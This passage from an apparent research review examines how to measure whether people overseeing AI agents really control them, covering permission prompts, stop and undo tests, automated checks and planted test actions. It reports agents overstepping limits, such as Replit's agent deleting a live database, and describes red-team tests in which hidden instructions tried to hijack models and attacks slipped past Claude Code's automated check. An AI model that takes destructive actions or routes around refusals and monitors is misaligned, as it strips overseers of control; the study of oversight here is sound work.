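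The scale measures a person's general beliefs about themselves, not how much control they felt during one session with an agent. When 91 of Tapal and colleagues' participants answered again two months later, their scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78 on the items about having agency and 0.74 on the items about lacking it. That stability is good in a measure of personality, but a traveller can firmly believe they control their own actions and still know they had no say in a booking the agent made at 3 a.m. The scale is more useful before a session, to identify people who would give high ratings to almost anything.

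Adapting its statements to a particular machine brings back the problem of mixed wording. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate each one for control, intention, predictability, free will, decision making and responsibility, then averaged the six ratings. Compared with a robot the user steered directly, the average in their statistical model was about 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale for a robot that acted by itself after the user had programmed it, and about 1.9 points lower for a fully autonomous robot.

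People therefore expected to keep much of their sense of agency over a robot they had taught. We can't tell from the average whether they expected to control the robot while it worked, or only felt that its behaviour reflected their intentions and that they would be held responsible for it. The six answers tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.85), but they could still have measured different things. A study of overseers should report the answer about control separately.

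In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 papers on agency and technologies that support thinking, and warn that ratings collected after an interaction miss changes during it. They found differences in brain activity when people believed an AI was helping them with a card game, and suggest tracking brain activity instead. Such differences could also come from attention or effort, so researchers would still have to check them against what people report.

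A simpler remedy is to ask at a few points during the session, as Didion and colleagues did after every 18 trials. Asking overseers after every prompt would give more detail, but it would also interrupt their work and might remind them to read more carefully, which would change the behaviour under study.

Scales that researchers create for a single study add further uncertainty. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which tested how people check an agent's finished work, reports a strong effect on confidence but lists its own 1-to-7 scale as a limitation.

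### Timing an action and its effect

Intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived time between an action and its effect, seems to avoid these problems because nobody has to answer a question about control. Researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways.

One method is the Libet clock task, which Haggard and colleagues used. Siebertz and Jansen report in *Is the temporal binding effect in the Libet clock-task* that when a press causes a tone, people typically judge the press to happen 10 to 20 milliseconds later, and the tone 40 to 90 milliseconds earlier, than when each happens alone.

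The other method is interval estimation, in which people judge the whole delay between an action and its effect. Researchers usually compare these judgments with judgments of the delay between two tones that people only hear. Didion and colleagues chose this method because the clock task takes a long time and is hard to combine with anything else that people have to watch. However, interval estimation can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted.

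The methods may measure different things. In an earlier study, Siebertz and Jansen found evidence that binding in the clock task and binding in interval estimation come from different processes. Within the clock task, the shift in the press and the shift in the tone are each fairly consistent for a given person, but they don't correlate with each other.

### Does binding reflect agency?

Psychologists also disagree about whether binding depends on acting intentionally. Marc Buehner and others argue that two events seem closer together in time whenever people perceive one as causing the other. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) describes two findings behind this view. An intentional action that doesn't cause the later event produces no binding, and a mechanical cause can produce binding without anyone acting.

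In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki and colleagues had participants in virtual reality press a button, watch a virtual hand press it, or see it move by itself. Binding was equally strong whether they pressed the button or watched the hand press it. In a follow-up experiment, participants still reported more agency when they had pressed it themselves, so binding didn't match the agency they reported.

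Wiesing and Zimmermann couldn't reproduce this result. They ran three versions of the experiment, each with 26 people, in which a tone followed the button press after 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds. The table gives the average estimated delay in milliseconds. Shorter estimates mean stronger binding.

| | Pressed the button | Watched a virtual hand press it | Saw the button move by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
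| Experiment 1 | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Experiment 2 | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Experiment 3 | 378 | 410 | 411 |

Each time, people estimated shorter delays when they pressed the button themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention matters, but they couldn't establish why Suzuki and colleagues found otherwise. They first guessed that people's estimates had drifted towards the average delay and hidden the difference. Presenting each delay in its own block should have reduced that drift, but it had no clear effect. They now suspect that the older study's hand-tracking equipment was less precise.

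Their result could also have another explanation, because participants moved their own hand only when they pressed the button, and body movements can themselves distort the perception of time. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) removed this difference in *Intentional Binding*. Their participants always pressed a key and saw a symbol change colour shortly afterwards. In one condition, the press seemed to cause the change. In the other, the symbols had been changing colour all along, so the change seemed as though it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible for the change only when they seemed to have caused it, but binding didn't differ between the conditions.

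Gutzeit and colleagues' comparison is the more relevant one for overseers, who almost always click on purpose but may or may not feel that the click made a difference. If binding can't distinguish an effect people think they caused from one they think would have happened anyway, it can't measure that feeling. One experiment that finds no difference doesn't settle the matter, but other evidence points the same way. Siebertz and Jansen describe an experiment in which a colour change in the clock hand shifted people's reports towards it, although nobody had caused or intended anything. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* adds that where researchers did find an effect of intention, it was rather small.

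Differences in binding between people also don't match differences in their ratings. Among Dewey and Knoblich's 78 participants, those with stronger binding didn't report more agency or show more sensory attenuation, the tendency to perceive a sound as quieter when one has caused it. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant correlation between binding and the Sense of Agency Scale in patients or the comparison group. In the flight simulator, however, binding and ratings both fell as automation increased, so the two can agree when conditions differ greatly.

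Tasks that last minutes raise further problems. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) cites evidence of binding over delays of up to four seconds, and suggests that the range depends on the delays people are used to in a task. Limerick and colleagues caution that binding may not suit interactions on much longer timescales. In a dissertation, Muth reproduced binding in sequences of several actions and events, but found that its results diverged from the ratings.

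An agent may take ten minutes to book a trip, and a person's estimate of that time will depend heavily on what they did while waiting. Binding also needs many repetitions. Didion and colleagues' first study used 120 rounds per person after 40 practice rounds, whereas an overseer might refuse three actions in an afternoon. If a refusal works, there may also be no effect to time. Binding might help researchers study how responsive an "approve" button feels, but ratings are the better measure of felt control over what an agent does.

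### Scoring real control

An agent's log of every click can't show on its own how much control the overseer had. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of accept and reject decisions is no evidence that the reviewer could tell good work from bad. A long conversation with the agent isn't evidence of control either, because it can consist mostly of replies such as "yes" or "fix this", as one interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* observed.

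The closest precedent for comparing felt with real control predates today's agents. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had people classify items with the help of an automatic system. They calculated how much of the outcome was the person's own contribution, then asked people to judge that contribution themselves. They call it responsibility, but in the causal sense, which is close to what real control means here. Their measure is:

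responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will choose. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the system's recommendation. The score, H(X | Y) / H(X), is 0 if the person always follows the system and 1 if their choices are unrelated to its recommendations. Suppose the system flags half of the items and the person agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags the item. Then H(X) is 1 bit, H(X | Y) is 0.47 bits and the score is 0.47.

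People's own judgements correlated strongly with the shares of responsibility that Douer and Meyer's model predicted, except among people who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system too little, so they took on more responsibility than was good for the result. An overseer can therefore have a large share in the outcome and make it worse.

The formula also gives a full score of 1 to someone who ignores the system and tosses a coin. Measuring whether an overseer gets what they want requires knowing which actions they want. Then a simple score is possible:

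real-control score = P(blocked given unwanted) − P(blocked given wanted)

This is a contingency (ΔP), which compares how often an action fails to go ahead when the overseer doesn't want it with how often it fails to go ahead when they do. Examples with invented overseers show how it works.

| Overseer | Unwanted actions blocked | Wanted actions blocked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
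| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Careful but imperfect | 70% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 |

An overseer who refuses every action changes the outcome, since the agent gets nothing done. Their score is still zero because their decisions don't depend on what the agent proposes. The score therefore measures the part of real control that most overseers care about, which is whether they can let the right actions through and stop the wrong ones. A negative score would mean that they blocked right actions more often than wrong ones.

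The score can be calculated for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers if unsafe requests are treated as unwanted. It was 0.37 (0.450 − 0.083) with the short description, 0.47 with the exact details of the action, and 0.55 with the original instruction and a log of earlier steps.

A study should still report both percentages, because different blocking habits can produce the same score. Blocking half of the unwanted actions and none of the wanted ones scores 0.5, as does blocking all of the unwanted ones and half of the wanted ones. Someone guarding a customer database might prefer the second pattern, but someone sorting holiday photos would find it frustrating.

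### Separating the overseer from the safeguards

An unwanted action may fail because the overseer refused it, because a standing rule stopped it or because an automated check did. If the overseer gets credit for all three, they will seem to have more control than they do. One way to separate them is to replay the session with every human decision set to "approve":

1. Before the session, save the agent's starting state, the rules and the settings of the automated checks.
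2. Let the overseer supervise the agent, and record which actions take effect.
3. Run the same session again in a test environment with the rules and checks switched on, but answer every prompt with "approve".
4. Subtract the score of the replay from the score of the original session.

In an invented example, an agent attempts 20 unwanted and 100 wanted actions. In the original session, 14 unwanted and 8 wanted actions do not go ahead, for a score of 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. In the replay, the rules and checks still stop 9 unwanted and 3 wanted actions, for a score of 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42. The overseer's answers to the prompts therefore added 0.20, and someone who looked only at the original session would have estimated the overseer's control at about three times that amount.

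How much real control people have depends on which other safeguards are running. In the planted-command study, testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which is what they contribute without the automated check. Only 0.6% of the dangerous commands were ones that testers blocked and the check would have missed, which is what testers add to the check. Both figures are correct, so researchers should state which one they are reporting.

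An overseer who wrote the rules should also get credit for the actions those rules block. A second replay without the rules, again with every prompt approved, would measure the combined effect of the overseer's rules and answers. It would also show where a rule does harm, such as a spending ban that stops the agent from paying for a taxi.

Replays are simple when the agent follows a script, but a live agent may act differently on each run, and an early refusal can change what follows. Researchers can start the agent from the saved state many times and compare the average results. They should compare final outcomes rather than count refusals, since an agent may find a way around them.

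### Testing whether stop and undo work

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that a person can have the authority to override any decision and still have little effect on what happens. Stop buttons are an example. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect a problem, how well and how fast they intervene, how much mental effort it takes and how well the system recovers.

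An experimenter can test how well a person can stop an agent by having the agent begin an unwanted action at a known moment. The delay before it halts is the time the person takes to notice, plus the time they take to reach and press the button, plus the time the system takes to respond. Suppose the agent is deleting two emails a second from a test inbox of 400. The person notices after 20 seconds and takes 15 more to find and press the button, and the agent takes 5 to halt. By then it has deleted 80 emails and 320 remain, so stopping it prevented 80% of the loss. If the person had been away from their desk and needed three more minutes, the agent would have deleted all 400 emails before they could stop it.

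Measuring the three parts separately shows what needs fixing. A faster system saves at most five seconds here, while an alert that helps people notice a problem could save far more. The test should also cover every device people might use, since Summer Yue could stop OpenClaw from her computer but not from her phone.

To test undo, researchers can record the state of the files, accounts and messages before the action, let the participant try to reverse it, and compare the result with the record. Restoring the 80 emails would count as full recovery if nothing else had happened. But if the agent had first forwarded one to a client, restoring the inbox wouldn't take back what the client had read. The time limit also matters, because an undo button that works for 30 seconds gives little control to someone who checks the results in the evening.

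### Comparing felt control with real control

If overseers block 40% of unwanted actions and rate their control at 5 out of 7, those figures don't show that they feel too much in control, because nobody told them which rating corresponds to 40%. One person may use 5 to mean "about average for software", and another to mean "I could have stopped it if I'd tried". Converting the scale to percentages hides this problem, because it assumes that people space their answers evenly from no control to complete control.

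Raw ratings can still show whether felt control changes when real control does. If one group has far more real control than another, and a large enough study finds the same average rating in both, then felt control isn't rising with real control. The ratings can't show which group is wrong, or whether both are.

To find that out, the researcher has to ask for felt control in the same units as the real-control score. Two questions are enough:

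- If the agent attempted ten more actions that you didn't want, how many would you stop?
- If it attempted ten more actions that you did want, how many would you block by mistake?

The expected score is the first answer minus the second, divided by ten. Where automated checks are also running, both the questions and the real score should cover only actions that would go ahead if the person approved everything. The answers record what people believe about their control, which may differ from how the work feels, so it is worth collecting an ordinary rating as well.

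Researchers then need to vary real control, for instance by changing how long people have to object before an action runs. They can describe the result with two numbers. The average gap is the mean of the expected score minus the real score, and it is positive when people overestimate their control on average. The slope is how much the expected score rises when the real score rises by one point. If people are perfectly calibrated, the gap is zero at every level of real control, so the slope is one.

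The next table compares two interfaces using invented numbers. People have either 5 or 30 seconds to object to each action. The first four columns of numbers are counts out of ten.

| | Unwanted blocked | Wanted blocked | Unwanted, expected | Wanted, expected | Real score | Expected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A, 5 seconds | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Interface A, 30 seconds | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
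| Interface B, 5 seconds | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Interface B, 30 seconds | 7 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

Interface A has an average gap of zero, but its users are not well calibrated. They feel equally in control whether they have 5 seconds or 30, so the slope is (0.4 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0. Interface B has an average gap of +0.2 and a slope of (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 1. Its users always overestimate their control, but they can tell when they have more of it.

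Someone who saw only the average gap would choose A, although the size of the error is 0.2 in every row. B is probably easier to fix, because warning its users that they catch about two fewer unwanted actions in ten than they expect would correct their estimates in both rows. The same warning would make A's users more accurate at 5 seconds but less accurate at 30 seconds.

Sensible guesses under uncertainty lean towards the middle, so a slope below one doesn't have to mean that people are fooling themselves. When researchers compare individuals, chance also flattens the slope. Someone who would block half of all unwanted actions in the long run has a one-in-eight chance of blocking none or all of the four in a session. Comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups reduces the effect of chance. Some groups should have high real control, so that the study can also detect underestimation.

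### A study protocol

A full study of permission prompts could combine these measures as follows. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Participants complete the Sense of Agency Scale and say which kinds of action they would want from an agent.
2. The software randomly assigns them to one of two prompt designs and to a short or long time limit for objecting.
3. They supervise an agent through 200 prompts while doing a second task, such as answering messages. Four of the agent's actions are unwanted.
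4. After the last prompt, and before they see any results, they state how many unwanted and wanted actions out of ten they would block. They also rate control, trust, confidence, responsibility and satisfaction separately.
5. They see how they did and answer the questions about control again.
6. The researchers debrief them and replay each session with every prompt approved.

The researchers plant the unwanted actions, which should vary in how hard they are to spot. One might delete a folder, another might buy travel insurance nobody asked for, and a third might send a file that an earlier step had filled with private data. Before the study, a separate group with plenty of time should judge whether each action goes beyond the task, because a participant who allows the insurance purchase because they want it hasn't missed an unwanted action. The session should also include some wanted actions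 that look suspicious, so that a participant who refuses anything containing the word "delete" doesn't get too high a score.

Choosing how rare the unwanted actions should be is difficult. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, half of the requests were unsafe, so volunteers had good reason to look for problems. At a more realistic rate of one in a thousand, most sessions would contain no unwanted actions, and the researchers would learn nothing from them. Four unwanted actions in 200, or 2%, is a compromise. Another group that sees 40 in 200 would show how much people's attention depends on finding problems. The score's formula doesn't include the rate of unwanted actions, so the groups' scores are directly comparable.

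The session must be long enough for attention to fade, as it may have after 50 prompts in the planted-command study. At 16 seconds each, 200 prompts take 53 minutes. Placing two unwanted actions among the first 50 prompts and two among the last 50 lets researchers compare the same person early and late, which that study could not do. Noticing one unwanted action may make people more watchful, so responses to the first one each person sees are worth analysing separately.

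The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the difference it should detect. Suppose people block 40% of unwanted actions with one prompt design and 60% with another. If each person saw one unwanted action, the study would need about 95 people per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person saw four, and the correlation between one person's results were 0.3, it would need about 45. That is more than a quarter of 95 because a careless person tends to miss several actions. With four actions per person and the same correlation, distinguishing 50% from 60% would take about 183 people per design. Showing that two designs produce equal felt control requires a separate equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how small a difference counts as none.

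Participants should answer the main questions before they see any results, because knowing the outcome can change how an action seems in retrospect. In *It's Not My Fault*, binding, a measure based on perceived timing, was weaker when an action led to a loss of money, even though people learned of the loss only after acting. Ratings of control probably shift too, since students in the light-bulb task claimed more control when the bulb lit up often. An overseer who has just learned that they missed three unwanted actions will report what they now know, which may be quite different from how they felt while clicking.

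The study could measure this effect directly. Many participants will have blocked some unwanted actions and missed others. At step 5, the software could show each of these participants one of their successes or one of their misses, chosen at random, and ask how much control they felt they had. It would reveal the rest of their results afterward. Since the two groups would have had the same real control on average, any difference in their answers would come from the example. No participant would have received false information.

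Participants should also have something to lose, such as a bonus that shrinks when an unwanted action goes through or when the work takes too long. This would imitate the pressures of a real job better than a flat fee. Researchers can tell participants from the start that the study evaluates how people work with agents, but participants who know about the seeded actions will look for them.

In the debriefing, the researchers should therefore explain which actions they planted, confirm that none did any damage and let people withdraw their data. They should also ask whether anyone suspected a test, so that they can check whether those people behaved differently. Some participants will be embarrassed to learn that they approved a dangerous command. The researchers can tell them that about 86% of the testers in the planted-command study did the same.

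## Designs that keep felt control in line with real control

An overseer who expects to stop five of every ten unwanted actions but stops only three feels more in control than they are. A better design might help them stop five, or feedback might teach them to expect three. Stopping more actions prevents more harm, but an accurate expectation at least gives them a reason to add other safeguards. A reassuring message or a setting that does nothing could widen the gap by raising their expectation to seven while they still stop three. Researchers have tested several such designs, but they have mostly measured what people catch or how they feel, and seldom whether the two match.

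### Fewer and clearer decisions

Asking people for approval less often can increase their real control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human approval to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing it as an agent proves reliable. The travel agent could then read the calendar without asking, but would need approval to buy a non-refundable ticket.

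This should help because people tire less and dangerous requests make up more of what they see. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found this effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

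Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter sends the overseer 50, including nine of the dangerous ones. Dangerous actions then make up 18% of the prompts instead of 1%. The overseer never sees the tenth dangerous action, but needs to catch only about 15% of the other nine to do as well as someone who answers all 1,000 prompts and catches 13.6% of the ten, the average rate in the planted-command study.

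The evidence that people catch more when they see fewer prompts is weak. In Yan's simulated day, a model filter cut the prompts from eighteen to ten and kept all seven that were overreach, yet people blocked no more of the overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result could differ on a day with hundreds. But testers in the planted-command study blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so preventing fatigue would not be enough.

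Approving a plan lets people make decisions while it is still easy to change course. Claude Code users push back on plans far more often than on single requests. But a plan gives them control only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Software could compare each action with the approved plan and ask again when the agent departs from it, though this would add prompts even when the agent has a good reason to depart.

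Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. If the travel agent holds the flight, hotel and taxi for a single review, the traveller can see that the hotel booking starts a day late, which they could miss when approving each booking separately. Grouping changes works only for actions that can wait.

The evidence for clearer prompts is stronger. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the fullest prompts approved far fewer unsafe requests than those with a short description, but took more than twice as long. Plain wording alone seems to help less, since people in Yan's study approved much of the overreach even when they had plain descriptions.

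Many prompts leave out an action's effect in the case at hand. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's automated check now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, so it can take into account what would be lost. A prompt could give a person the same information. "This will discard three days of changes to 14 files" is easier to judge than "git reset --hard". The description has to be accurate, however, because a wrong one could mislead even people who would have understood the command. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan tested whether better descriptions bring felt control closer to real control.

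### Limits, delays and automated checks

An enforced limit works even when nobody is paying attention. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. The automated check is meant never to approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies. But firm limits also stop actions the user wants, as a spending ban did in Yan's study when it blocked the ride to the airport.

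Limits on agents also tend to loosen over time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, which examined 21 agent products in April 2026, points out that every "always allow" click widens what an agent may do, and that the products had no principled way to narrow it again. It describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 after an overly broad configuration had let it change live data during development work. Permissions that expire after a task or a month would counter this loosening, though people would have to answer some permission requests again. Having an AI model write the rules instead could leave gaps, since AgentSpec, one system the paper cites, produced only 71% of the necessary rules.

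A delay with an undo button gives people time to step in, but only if it lasts until they next check. Suppose an agent sends emails at a steady rate from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and the overseer checks the outbox once, at 8 p.m. If the agent holds each message for an hour, the overseer can stop only the last twelfth of the day's messages. A 12-hour hold would let them stop any of them, but the agent would be useless for urgent replies. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more generally that oversight can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work alone.

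Making people wait before they can click is a weaker measure. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier visual search experiment in which a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. An undo button could raise felt control more than real control if people still count on it after the time limit has passed. Showing the time left should reduce that risk.

Automated checks have the strongest results so far. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of planted commands. Anthropic also graded flagged real sessions and found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of those in auto mode, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

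Outside testers ran harder tests of the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with instructions hidden in the material they were reading. None succeeded with the check on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to prevent.

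### Feeling protected by a review that nobody does

These results cover everything the whole system stops, so they don't show how much the overseer stops. Critics can argue that with an automated check in place, people still feel protected by a review they no longer do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* raises a related worry that when safeguards work invisibly, users can't tell how far to trust them or why one has blocked something legitimate.

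At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, the check blocked an action in about 10% of sessions. Users saw no refusal in the rest. A session without a refusal could mean that the agent did nothing dangerous or that the check missed a dangerous action.

Control can also return to the user at a bad moment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user then has to judge requests, perhaps after weeks without practice, in a session where the agent keeps attempting actions that the check flags as risky. Mitchell and colleagues connect this kind of problem with what Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as the "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to take over as a system does more by itself.

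The critics are probably right about how users feel, but that doesn't make manual approval better. In the planted-command study, people caught almost nothing that the check missed, so users who stop reading prompts may lose very little real protection. They can reasonably believe that something will probably stop a harmful command, but they are mistaken if they believe they would have noticed it themselves. An interface could make that difference clear by listing what the check reviewed, what it blocked and which actions nobody looked at.

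Developers can also test whether their checks work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes someone who supervised AI agents writing software and deliberately recreated known failures to see whether the automated tests caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," this person said. The project's checks covered 69 of 84 security concerns that people outside the project had identified. An overseer who saw only passing tests would not have known about the other 15.

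### Test items in airport X-ray screening

Overseers can learn how much they miss if test actions are planted among an agent's real ones. Airports have long used the same idea, called threat image projection. The system inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the system projected it. If the item was projected, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag. A message also appears after a miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that real threats are so rare that screeners would seldom get feedback on their detection without such messages.

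The system also gives each screener a catch rate. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, compared these rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. The rates came from nearly 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners found the real item in 79% of the covert tests, and those with higher catch rates on projected images did better. A catch rate one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

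However, the projected images were easier to catch than the real items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of the projected images shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats. Some images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise ones they have seen before. Showing overseers their personal catch rates could therefore make them feel more in control than they are. If an agent's test actions were all as obvious as "delete everything", overseers would get excellent scores and still approve actions that are dangerous in subtler ways.

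A personal catch rate also takes a long time to establish. Buser and colleagues needed between 93 and 189 projected images per screener, depending on the half-year, to rank screeners with the minimum reliability that researchers usually accept (0.7). They recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person, which took 159 to 324 images. An overseer who answers 50 prompts a day, of which 2% are tests, would need 100 working days to see 100 tests. If they caught four of the first ten, their long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. If they caught 40 of 100, the range would be 31% to 50%. Until each overseer has seen enough tests, a team's combined rate would be more precise, although it wouldn't show how well any one member is doing.

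Test items can also improve detection. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Most displays contained neither. Adding extra displays that always contained one of the two raised the share of targets found in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection in the ordinary displays improved mainly for the letter that appeared in 80% of the extra displays, rising from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been due to chance.

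About half of the students were told after each extra display whether they had been right. The benefit didn't depend significantly on this feedback, and Becker and colleagues think the extra displays worked mostly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because it ensures that people see the targets they missed. If their result applies to overseeing agents, an overseer tested only with deletions will get better at noticing deletions but may still miss an email to the wrong client.

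Testing takes time, and it may also lead overseers to let a real danger through because they mistake it for another test. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports, where screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system projected nothing. The researchers advise airports to keep running covert tests alongside the projections.

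Buser and colleagues measured how much screeners caught but didn't measure how much the screeners thought they caught. Their data are good evidence on how to establish a person's catch rate, but they can't show whether learning that rate corrects the person's sense of control.

### Feedback, previews and drills

The coding-agent study in *Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to testing this. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and then they did three more. They fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. The share of silent-defect tasks that reached each stage of checking shows where they improved:

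| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required one | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Tested something specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

With feedback, people were no more likely to do an extra check, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice alone might explain the improvement, because no comparison group did both rounds without feedback.

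Confidence did not become better calibrated. On tasks with silent defects, it averaged 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Steady confidence can be reasonable if people respond to a bad result by checking harder. The average gap between confidence and performance may well have shrunk, because performance rose towards what people already believed. But they still couldn't tell which of their solutions needed another look.

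The feedback may have been too limited to change this. Each person had seen only one silent defect by then, and they learned how three solutions had turned out but not how often they catch hidden mistakes. A stronger version would ask people to predict their results and then show them the comparison, for example, "You expected to stop eight of the last ten test actions, and you stopped four."

Rules need a different kind of feedback, because their effects are hard to see. A preview could apply a new rule to the agent's past actions before the user saves it. A programmer about to allow every command that begins with "python" might learn that the rule would have let through 212 of last month's 240 requests, including three that deleted files. Someone choosing "ask" for all spending might learn that they would still get six prompts a day. Yan describes Janus, a system that turns a single decision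 into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one, the sort of mismatch a preview could reveal. But a preview only covers what the agent has already tried, so it gives no warning of new behaviour.

An employer could run stop-button drills, similar to fire drills, by asking overseers how many emails they would expect to lose in the test-inbox exercise and later running it unannounced. Someone who predicted 10 and lost 80 would see how far they had overestimated their control. A drill requires a test account and a few minutes, though people who know one is coming that week will probably react faster than usual. None of the studies described here tested previews or drills, so the case for both rests on reasoning so far.

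### Making people commit to a judgement first

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt the habit of accepting whatever the machine proposes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them, in which people had to decide before seeing an AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. The analysis covered 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some people got its advice and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

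| | No AI | Advice straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong decision | n/a | 30% | 26% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Got the whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

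Cognitive forcing clearly reduced the harm from bad advice about the ingredient. Seeing wrong advice straight away lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of those points. For the whole decision, it reduced how often people followed bad advice from 30% to 26%, but that difference could have been chance. People without AI still did best on the questions where the AI's advice was wrong, although they did much worse overall.

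Cognitive forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking got the whole decision right more often with cognitive forcing (11% versus 2%), while the gain for others was small and uncertain (6% versus 3%). Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues asked about trust, difficulty and preference, but not about control, so they didn't test whether people's sense of control matched the control they had.

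Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* reports that some research suggests cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on plans, which makes their study more relevant to agents. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the plans each contained one planted error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated. Some people first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

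People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for the task and personal traits, however, the assumptions group had lower odds of an accurate judgement than the group without questions. Faulty plans were also easier to judge than sound ones in that analysis, although the raw results showed the opposite. The outcome may have been coded backwards. Until that is clear, the experiment is weak evidence for adding such questions.

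Participants also rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either kind alone, though the combination didn't significantly reduce acceptance of faulty work. A design can therefore seem helpful without improving people's judgement. Didion and colleagues recommend systems that encourage people to reflect on their actions and judge their responsibility deliberately. But reflection can only correct people's sense of control if they have the facts they need, such as what a harmless-looking script deletes.

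A 15-second question on each of 100 daily prompts would also take 25 minutes a day, and people would probably learn to answer it by habit. The question makes more sense for a rare request that could empty a bank account.

### Raising only the feeling

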